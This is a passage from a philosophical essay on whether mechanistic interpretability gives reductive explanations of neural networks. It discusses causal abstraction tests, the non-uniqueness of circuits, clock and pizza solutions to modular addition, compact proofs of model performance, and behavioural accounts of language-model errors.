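The premise that changes most is that the macro account brings out those features and is correct for a peg of any material. Nobody doubts the peg's geometry, but an account of a trained network is usually a conjecture. For example, a million tests on non-negative numbers would support the claim that the rival network returns the distance, even though the claim is false. Mechanistic accounts can also be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* describes how two research groups gave apparently valid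 but contradictory explanations of the same model.

One of Sober's replies is weaker for neural networks. He said that unity is a reason to accept a theory but is irrelevant once everyone accepts both the geometry and the particles. With a network, people usually accept the weights but are still deciding whether to accept the macro account, so its simplicity and its success with new inputs count as evidence for it. The micro-derivation can also test the macro account, which it didn't do for the peg. A single forward pass that contradicts a macro account refutes that account, at least as an exact account.

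Putnam concluded that deducing a fact need not explain it, and this holds for networks about as far as it did for pegs. The forward pass for the inputs 5 and 3 explains why the output was 2, but not why the network always returns the distance between its inputs. However, someone who rejects a large network's forward pass as an explanation can't assume that we already have a better one.

### Kitcher's premises

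Kitcher denied that classical genetics contains general laws to derive, and research on neural networks also seems to lack them so far. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that sparse autoencoders neither rely on general laws nor produce them, and that the same is true of the usual searches for circuits, which are groups of connected components that perform a task. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved. Even without general laws, a particular network's regularities can be puzzling and need explanation.

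He also denied that bridge principles could define a gene in molecular terms. A bridge principle is easy to state for the distance network and its rescaled versions. A unit handles the cases in which a is larger if it multiplies a by some positive number and b by the negative of that number. For a language model, different methods and settings yield different sets of features, so researchers have several candidates and no agreed way to choose among them.

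Kitcher argued mainly that meiosis belongs with all other processes that separate pairs, and that these processes have no common molecular description. The rescaled distance networks do have a common description in terms of their weights, which combines the bridge principle just given with the requirement that the outgoing weights compensate. A micro-level account could therefore identify what these networks share, much as Waters said molecular biology could for meiosis. The class of everything that returns a distance is far more varied. It includes pocket calculators, printed tables and, for non-negative numbers, the rival network, and its members may have nothing in common except what they return. Strevens's procedure would probably stop at the middle account, before reaching that class. How much of Kitcher's argument applies to real networks therefore depends on how much networks that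 learn the same task separately differ from one another. They may differ only as the rescaled networks do, or as much as the distance network and its rival.

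## Testing whether a coarse account is true of a network

Two networks can agree on every tested input and still work differently. Looking at their activations helps only if there is a rule for deciding when activations match a proposed mechanism. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) offer one in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, and ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of those facts. Researchers can also set any activation in a network to any value and see what happens, so they can carry out interventions that philosophers usually have to imagine for other systems, such as storms.

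### Swapping a sum

Suppose someone proposes that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first calculating S = a + b and then adding c. This algorithm is the high-level model. Its variables are a, b, c, S and the output, and it has rules for calculating S and the output. The network is the low-level model, and its variables are its activations.

An alignment connects the algorithm to the network by assigning a separate group of units to each variable and giving a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of that variable. Some units may belong to no group. In the simplest case, one unit's activation is a + b and another's is c. In another network, S might be half of one activation or the sum of five. An alignment is thus a set of bridge principles for one network, and they need to translate only from the activations to the algorithm.

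Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation from activations to the algorithm's values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every such i,

τ(the network's state after i) = the algorithm's state after ω(i)

The researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. She also translates the intervention itself into those terms and carries it out on the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same values.

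Setting activations to arbitrary numbers could put the network into a state that no input produces and that has no translation. Geiger and colleagues therefore rely on interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run into another. To test the proposal about S, a researcher could run the network on a base input of (1, 2, 3) and copy from a source input of (4, 5, 6):

1. In the algorithm, the source gives S = 4 + 5 = 9.
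2. Putting that 9 in place of the base's own S, which is 3, makes the algorithm return 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations aligned with S.
4. Run the network on the base, replace the same activations with the recorded ones, and let the calculation continue. The network passes if it returns 12.

Left alone, the network returns 6 for the base and 15 for the source, so 12 is not the correct sum for either input. Even so, this one swap is weak evidence. Someone who thought that the network starts with b + c, or with a + c, would also have predicted 12, because each number in the source is three more than its counterpart in the base. A different source separates the three proposals:

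| Proposed first step | Prediction with source (4, 5, 6) | Prediction with source (5, 4, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 11 + 1 = 12 | 14 + 1 = 15 |
| a + c | 10 + 2 = 12 | 15 + 2 = 17 |

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source, so researchers usually test a sample. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score measures how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

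A perfect score is evidence of conditional irrelevance. The pairs 4 and 5, 2 and 7, and 8 and 1 all add up to 9 but may produce different activations in the units aligned with S. "Set S to 9" is therefore ambiguous, just as "make the target red" was for the pigeon. If the network returns 12 whichever of these activations the researcher inserts, the differences between them don't matter to the output once S is fixed. The test covers only activations that some input produces, since the researcher never inserts any others.

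An algorithm can get every output right and still fail. One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers:

y = ½ × [ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a + b)]

For 5 and 3 this gives ½ × (2 + 0 + 8) = 5. The first two units are the same as in the distance network. Geiger and colleagues simplify the network to an algorithm that checks whether a is at least as large as b, then returns a if it is and b if it isn't. A swap shows that this is not the exact abstraction they present it as. Suppose we insert the first two activations for (5, 3), which are 2 and 0, into the run on (1, 10). In the algorithm, the same swap sets the result of the check to "a is at least as large", so it returns 1. The network returns ½ × (2 + 0 + 11) = 6.5. The outputs differ because the network's units carry the size of the difference between a and b, while the algorithm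 keeps only which is larger. An account that keeps both activations predicts 6.5, so it passes this test.

A score of 90% leaves one swap in ten unexplained and doesn't show why. The algorithm may be exactly right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or the alignment may have missed some of the units that carry S. Geiger and colleagues also allow measures of how far apart the two models are, and these can hide as much. In one example, they compare ordinary addition with a model that adds only multiples of ten. Rounding 17 and 25 down to multiples of ten and then adding them gives 30, while adding them first and then rounding down gives 40. The average difference between the two methods is 4.5, but the difference is 10 for the 45% of pairs whose last digits add up to ten or more, and 0 for the others. A list of the failures would show that the coarse model lacks carrying, but the average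 doesn't.

When a swap produces an output that differs from the coarse account's prediction, the forward pass still derives that output. In these cases, a defender of micro-derivations can fairly say that only the derivation is true of the network.

### Choosing an alignment

In many networks no single unit corresponds to S. Suppose that two units have the activations

u = S + 3c  
v = S − c

and that the output is their average, which is S + c. For (1, 2, 3), u is 12 and v is 0. For (4, 5, 6), they are 27 and 3. Copying u from the second run into the first gives 13.5, and copying v gives 7.5, so neither unit passes alone. But S is always (u + 3v)/4, and c is always (u − v)/4. A researcher who wants S to be 9 while c stays at 3 can set u to 18 and v to 6, and the network then returns 12.

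Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. The researcher proposes an algorithm, and the program adjusts a map from the activations to new variables until swapping those variables has the predicted effect as often as possible. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) cites a study that applied the method to the language model Alpaca-7B and found alignments with algorithms that use two true-or-false variables. Such findings depend on the assumption that the match between the network and the algorithm holds under intervention, and the paper argues that researchers should state such assumptions.

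The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit the test is empty. Under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task. Two of the assumptions do most of the work:

- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
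- In every layer, there are some activations that would produce any output one might want.

Given these, the map can act as an enormous lookup table. It identifies the base and source inputs from their activations, looks up what the algorithm would return after the swap, and supplies activations that make the network return it. The map is then what determines the algorithm's output, and the network might not implement the algorithm at all.

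The network with u and v violates the first assumption. Its activations are the same for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), although b + c is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second, so no map, however complicated, could recover b + c from them. More generally, Geiger and colleagues note that an alignment fails if two inputs produce the same activations but require different values of a high-level variable. So even with unlimited maps, the test can refute an account that needs information the network has discarded. But language models seem to discard very little. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that the first assumption is nearly true of them in practice, and prove that, before training, it almost surely holds for transformers, the usual design for language models.

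### Alignments with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a program could actually find such maps. Their first task was to compare two pairs of objects, each described by four numbers, and say whether the pairs were alike, meaning both matched or both didn't. They trained networks with three layers of 16 units, which got over 99% of the answers right. One of the algorithms they tried to align with these networks checks each pair separately and then compares the results. They used three kinds of map:

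- The simplest picked out groups of individual units.
- Linear maps mixed activations in fixed proportions.
- Non-linear maps were themselves neural networks, with up to ten layers.

Each map was fitted on 1.28 million swaps and tested on another 10,000. The algorithm fitted the first two layers much better than the third when the maps were linear, but it fitted all three almost perfectly when they were non-linear. The most complicated non-linear maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights, on a task with only two possible answers.

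The second experiment used four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences with the name of the person receiving something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the recipient from the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% on all four models before training, when their weights were still random.

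The theorem applies only to networks that perform the task, so the result for untrained models goes beyond it. An untrained model can't identify the recipient, so when a swap changes its output, the change can't come from a procedure for identifying the recipient. A perfect score with a powerful map is therefore very weak evidence that a network implements a particular algorithm.

### Restricting the map and testing new cases

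The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-weight model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, linear maps' scores roughly tracked the model's performance. Maps with eight non-linear layers scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps but that they can't formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests they too can learn part of the task.

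*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model, although such representations occur in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. That makes linear maps a sensible starting point. But *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that linear maps can mislead by combining causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the proposed variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The most restricted linear maps, which only rotate the space of activations, avoid some of these errors but fail on tasks that need more flexibility. They would also fail on the network with u and v, because no rotation separates S from c.

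Testing the map on unfamiliar cases is a better safeguard. In Sutter and colleagues' main language experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names that had appeared in training. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment with the untrained 410-million-weight model. The trained model still aligned perfectly with a non-linear map and reasonably well with a linear one. A lookup table would have no entries for the new names, so the alignment with the trained model must have captured something more general.

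The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Success with new names is therefore evidence for the account, but only as it applies to names. The account might still fail for sentences with a different structure. A LessWrong post about a "small foundational puzzle" gives a simple example in which a high-level model agrees exactly with a low-level one on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) but makes a wrong prediction for (1, 0).

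### Several accounts of the same network

Even with a simple alignment, several accounts may pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could check a very large share of the possible accounts. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

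They looked for accounts in two ways. First, they started from an algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both", and searched for units that pass every swap. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm. Second, they started from a circuit that gives the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and assigned a simple logical operation to each of its units. They found 85 such circuits, with 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

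Other networks gave the same result. In a larger set of experiments, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of accounts, but using more than four tasks made no clear further difference.

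Méloux and colleagues call two accounts incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of the disagreements are less serious than this suggests. For one XOR network, they list the four algorithms, out of 56, that passed. The first requires that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The second rules out both inputs being 1 and rules out neither being 1. These two algorithms use the same units, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one into the other. The third and fourth algorithms are related in the same way.

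Other accounts differ only over situations that no input to the network can produce. In two interpretations of one circuit, the last unit receives two values. On the first interpretation, it outputs 1 whenever the first value is 0. On the second, it outputs 1 only when the first value is 0 and the second is 1. They disagree only when both values are 0, which never happens when the network runs normally. A researcher could create this case by copying the two values from different runs, and the result would count against one of the interpretations. Méloux and colleagues required interpretations of circuits to fit only the activations that ordinary inputs produce.

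More interventions can therefore eliminate some of the rival accounts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about networks with two parallel pathways, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit containing either pathway alone passes the test, but adding interventions on single components removes the ambiguity in that case. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that researchers should have to justify causally whatever an account leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest account would be enough, since a rival may have only one more unit.

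Some rival accounts pass every swap test. Suppose a network copies a, b and c into three separate units and then adds all three in a single step. If S is aligned with the first two units, every swap gives the result that "a + b first" predicts. But "b + c first" also passes when its sum is aligned with the last two units, as does "a + c first" when its sum is aligned with the first and third. All three are false as claims about the order of the steps, because the network adds no pair first. The swaps establish only that each pair of units affects the output through its sum alone, which is true of all three pairs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise notes that exact agreement under interventions does not settle where in a network each high-level variable is represented.

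Non-uniqueness also occurs beyond toy networks, though its extent varies from case to case. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested pretrained language models from three families on ordinary questions, trying every subset of the groups of neurons that a typical study would report. Different small groups often worked equally well when the model's confidence in its answer was low, but less often when it was high. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends care in writing about "the circuit" for a behaviour, because researchers often use that phrase when they have only found a circuit that reproduces it.

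### Perfect scores at every level

If an account passes the test with a simple alignment, on inputs unlike those used to find the alignment, there is good reason to believe the network's output depends on its activations in the way the account describes.

But accounts at very different levels can all get perfect scores. A complete list of the activations, aligned with itself, passes every swap. So does the statement that the network returns a + b + c, if true, because it has no intermediate variables to swap. The account in terms of S falls between these two in detail and can also score 100%. Sober could accept all three scores and still hold that the choice between the accounts is a matter of taste, because leaving out detail doesn't raise the score.

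Geiger and colleagues connect the merging of several values into one with Yablo's pigeon, and say that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose of the explanation. In the network with u and v, S explains why replacing 4 and 5 with 2 and 7 leaves the output unchanged, but explaining why copying u alone gave 13.5 requires the two activations and the way the network averages them. For the network that adds everything in one step, "a + b first", "b + c first" and "a + c first" all get perfect scores, but a better explanation of why the order of the inputs never matters is that the network gives all three numbers the same weight and adds them together.

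## Networks that do the same task by different means

Two networks that agree on every input may differ trivially, like the distance network and its rescaled copies, or they may reach their answers in different ways. Researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, which starts again from zero at a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock (10 + 3 − 12 = 1). Separately trained networks can all learn to do such sums perfectly and still end up with different weights, which makes modular addition a real case of multiple realizability.

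### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Their main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It showed grokking, getting nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

They found that the network treats numbers as positions on a circle. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the frequency. The procedure is then:

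1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and do the same for b.
2. Multiply and combine these coordinates to get the point for a + b. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). A sum of 113 or more goes past a full turn, so it starts again from zero automatically.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
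4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency hardly separates the right answer from its nearest rivals. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, but 45 scores −0.99 at frequency 35. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five counted equally, the right answer would always total 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

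A sum of five such waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing those five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. So most of the detail in the weights was unnecessary for the right answers and slightly hurt performance.

### The clock and the pizza

In the same year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks sometimes use another procedure. They worked with p = 59, called Nanda and colleagues' procedure the clock, and called the new one the pizza. The two differ in the second step. The clock multiplies coordinates in order to add angles, whereas the pizza just averages the points for a and b, so the result lies inside the circle. The averages for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the network can work out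 the answer from that line. At each frequency, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))  
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance between the average and the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10, so a pizza network with only this circle can't tell them apart. There are no exact opposites when p is odd, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. Other frequencies order the numbers differently around the circle, so pairs that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles got every answer right.

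The choice of procedure seemed to depend on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each piece of the input contributes. Networks with fixed attention learned the pizza, and those with ordinary attention learned the clock. Zhong and colleagues also built networks between these two types and found a fairly sharp boundary between the procedures, which moved with the width of the network. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers met a strict criterion for placing the numbers on circles. Others placed them on lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

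### Later revisions

On this evidence, even a simple task had several quite different solutions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue instead that the clock and pizza algorithms are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

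The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but a network can use approximate information instead. At each frequency, some of its units respond to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. For 113, the nearest neighbours of 37 are 29 and 45 at frequency 14, and 79 and 108 at frequency 35. Each group includes wrong answers, but only the right answer is near the middle of every group.

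McCracken and colleagues also prove that a few random frequencies are enough. By their formula, six frequencies give at least a 90% chance, for p = 113, that the right answer always leads by more than a tenth of the highest possible total. If p were a hundred times as large, nine would be enough. In their experiments, with networks of one to four layers and both prime and composite p, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p, as the theory predicts.

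Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable step for representing the numbers are an exception, because they learn all of the roughly p/2 possible frequencies. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) had already presented weights, worked out by hand, for a simple network of this sort. Adding a layer or a trainable representation reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

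Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock occurs in practice as Zhong and colleagues described it. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of the clock and the other of the pizza, and looked at the sums that the first layer of units computes before applying ReLU. In both networks these sums formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape that averaging produces. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable. A third design, which keeps the coordinates of a and b separate, produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of that surface, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all of these networks as one family.

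This correction to the claim about the first layer seems convincing, since it rests partly on the same networks. But a shared disc in the first layer doesn't explain why the two networks still behaved differently when each had only three circles left. The pizza formula was also too simple. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that pizza networks add a weaker wave at twice each main frequency, which compensates on pairs that are nearly opposite and brings the scores closer to those of a clock.

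### A kind between the weights and the task

Kitcher held that Mendel's second law holds because meiosis is a PS-process. Similarly, one could suggest that these networks succeed because each adds up waves of several frequencies that all peak at the right answer. This description is less detailed than a list of the weights, since it doesn't specify which frequencies a network uses, how many units each frequency gets, or whether the network multiplies or averages, but it is more detailed than "the network adds", which is also true of a pocket calculator with the right program. How well it explains the networks' success depends on exactly what is to be explained.

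The forward pass explains why one network answered 37 for 100 + 50, just as it explained the distance network's output. The account in terms of waves is shorter and also shows why 45 scored lower than 37. The answer 45 did almost as well as 37 at frequency 14 but very badly at frequency 35. Calculating the exact score for 37 still requires the forward pass.

The waves explain much better than the weights why all these networks are accurate, even on pairs they never saw in training. At each frequency, the score depends on how far c is from a + b, so the right answer scores highest whether or not the pair was in the training data. The pizza's extra factor doesn't change this, because it is the same for every c. It only makes some frequencies count for less on some pairs, which is harmless if enough others remain. The difference between multiplying and averaging is therefore close to conditionally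 irrelevant to accuracy, once a network has enough frequencies. Some of the uniformity comes from selection, though, since Zhong and colleagues' main comparison included only networks that had reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles.

So there does seem to be a kind of the sort Kitcher was looking for, but it doesn't support everything he said about kinds. The networks have a common description in terms of weights, at least approximately, whereas Kitcher claimed that PS-processes have no common molecular description. In a typical first-layer unit, as McCracken and colleagues describe it, the incoming weights for a and b follow two waves of the same frequency, and the outgoing weights follow a third, whose shift is the sum of the other two shifts. This is a bridge principle that covers many networks without listing the weights of any, so these networks fit Waters's view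 of meiosis better than Kitcher's.

The kind includes some very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, after it had learned to add numbers presented as pictures. But some networks that can do modular addition fall outside the kind, so the explanation of why the small networks are accurate doesn't apply to them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on one example, Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model reuses the base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, not a separate circle of twelve months.

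The third question is why the networks differ from one another, which their common features can't explain. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random weights at the start of training. Errors on nearly opposite pairs come from averaging, which the account in terms of waves leaves out. Merging the clock and the pizza into one procedure is a mistake when explaining these differences, even if it is right when explaining accuracy.

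### Checking every pair

A much simpler way to establish that a network adds correctly modulo 113 is to run it on all 12,769 pairs. But as with the million forward passes for the distance network, the results don't explain why every answer is correct. They would look much the same if the network had memorized a table of answers.

A reductionist can correctly reply that the record of every activation includes the waves. Nanda and colleagues found them by analysing activations and weights, but they had to compare activations across many pairs to identify the common feature. Yip and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier work that described one layer by listing its outputs for all inputs, which they say does not amount to an "insight-rich explanation".

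### Proofs that use the mechanism

If knowing the mechanism adds something, a proof of the network's performance that uses it should need less computation than running every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on a different task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all. On average the networks got 99.92% right.

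Each network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 40 gets nearly 500 times as much as 35. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, nearly all of which use this account of the mechanism. Wherever the account leaves something out, the proofs assume the worst case, so the guarantee would be weak if the account were false, but it would still hold.

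One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the network returns 40 for every input that ends in 12, includes a 40, and contains no numbers other than 5, 12 and 40. Suppose it also does this when 9s replace the 5s. Then it must return 40 for the input 5, 9, 40, 12. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The table gives averages for all 151 networks. "Unexplained quantities" are the numbers one would still have to find by observation if the proof's assumptions about the mechanism were correct.

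| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Also use the account of attention | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third saves much less arithmetic and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks themselves are no less accurate. The guarantee falls because the account of attention is only approximately true and the proof assumes that all the deviations from it lower accuracy as much as they can.

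Later work used such proofs to compare rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had explained such networks by generalizing Nanda and colleagues' procedure, and Stander and colleagues had then proposed a different mechanism. Wu and colleagues could not use either explanation to prove a useful accuracy guarantee with less computation than checking every pair. They found structure missing from both explanations, and their own explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the other 55%, the weaker guarantee could mean that the explanation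 is wrong or only that the proof's bound is too loose.

Yip and colleagues returned to modular addition and explained the layer of a pizza network that earlier researchers had treated as a black box. Each unit in the layer contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve. That area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the score that a clock network computes. This let them bound the layer's error without running it on every pair of inputs.

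### Shortness and explanation

A plausible measure of explanation combines the shortness of a proof with the strength of its guarantee. Length alone isn't enough, because the shortest proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%, which explains nothing. There is some evidence that the combined measure tracks whether an account is true. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found stronger guarantees for networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone, although the relationship was moderate.

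A proof can become shorter without explaining more. A pizza network with fixed attention averages its inputs, so it must give the same answer for 100 + 50 as for 50 + 100. A proof that uses this symmetry has to check only 6,441 pairs instead of 12,769, and its guarantee is just as strong. The symmetry is a real fact about the mechanism, but it explains only why any mistakes would come in pairs, not why the network makes none.

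A good explanation may not lead to a short proof. When Gross and colleagues simplified three parts of the attention calculation separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless, although the actual error was small. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. Better techniques for bounding errors can also improve the guarantee without changing the account of what the network does. For one simplified description of attention, they raised the guarantee from 28.4% to 67.5% with about the same amount of computation.

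Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat compact proofs as a direct test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, which are only two of the virtues they want it to have. That seems the right way to use them. Gross and colleagues had worked out how their networks find the largest number before they wrote the proofs, and they say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Their account of the mechanism also shows where to expect mistakes, which a guaranteed percentage does not. The copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, so mistakes are likely when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

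A short proof with a strong guarantee therefore measures compression, and compression is good evidence that someone has found a pattern covering many inputs. Interventions can then help to show whether that pattern is what makes the answers right. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from their network, its accuracy fell to chance. Symmetry alone can't explain why answers are right, since a network could treat 100 + 50 and 50 + 100 exactly alike and get both wrong.

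## Coarse accounts of language model behaviour

Nobody can yet prove much about a chatbot's accuracy the way Gross and colleagues did for networks that pick the largest of four numbers. But researchers can often predict what a language model will do from its training, its instructions or the reasoning it writes before it answers, without looking at its activations. These behavioural accounts leave out even more than the account of waves in modular addition does, but some of them still explain a good deal.

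### Predicting errors from the training text

GPT-4 could decode a message with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet, correctly returning "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted 12 places, it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The two tasks take the same steps, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12.

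McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted differences of this kind from the models' training in next-word prediction, the same starting point that Ku and colleagues use. Biologists reason similarly about birds. Clark's nutcrackers live on thousands of seeds that they have buried, so one would expect them to have good spatial memory, and they do better on tests of it than scrub jays, which depend less on buried seeds. McCoy and colleagues expected language models to do better on common tasks as well as when the right answer is a probable piece of text, and they expected the probability of the input to matter less. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Some of the results for GPT-4 were:

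| Task | What varied | Accuracy when common or probable | Accuracy when rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | the version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | the input | 21% | 11% |

Probability theory suggests why the answer should matter so much. A model that can't apply a cipher reliably has to weigh how well each possible answer fits the coded message against how probable that answer is in the first place:

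P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

In an invented example, the right answer fits the message 100 times better than a wrong one. If both are equally probable as text, the right answer is favoured 100 to 1. If the right answer is a jumble of words that is 10,000 times less probable as text, the wrong answer is favoured 100 to 1. A model that worked like this would tend to turn jumbles into sentences. GPT-4 did something similar when asked only to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. Given a jumble that started "It few with it to lying", it produced a near-sentence that started "It flew with a few kinds".

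The account explains a pattern in the errors of two models with different weights, without mentioning the weights of either. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 wrote about the apocalypse in particular. It also doesn't identify the mechanism. GPT-4 might have had a stored table for shifts of 13 and none for 12, or used one procedure for both and carried it out less reliably for 12.

McCoy and colleagues considered only next-word prediction and left the training that teaches a model to follow instructions for later work. In 2024 McCoy and some of the same colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but was still more accurate when the task or the answer was probable. Training for reasoning had weakened the effect of probability but not removed it, at least in this early reasoning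 model.

All of this evidence comes from comparing tasks rather than from changing a model's training data. A more direct test would train two models on texts that differ only in how often each cipher occurs, but this is hardly practical for a model as large as GPT-4.

### Memorizing urns

With small networks, researchers can vary the training itself. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did this to study in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In one of their three settings, a small transformer sees a series of balls drawn from an urn, each of which goes back before the next draw, and has to predict the next ball. The training draws come from a fixed collection of urns, each with its own mix of colours. There are two good ways to make the prediction:

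- The memorizing predictor knows all the training urns. It works out which of them the draws probably came from and predicts accordingly.
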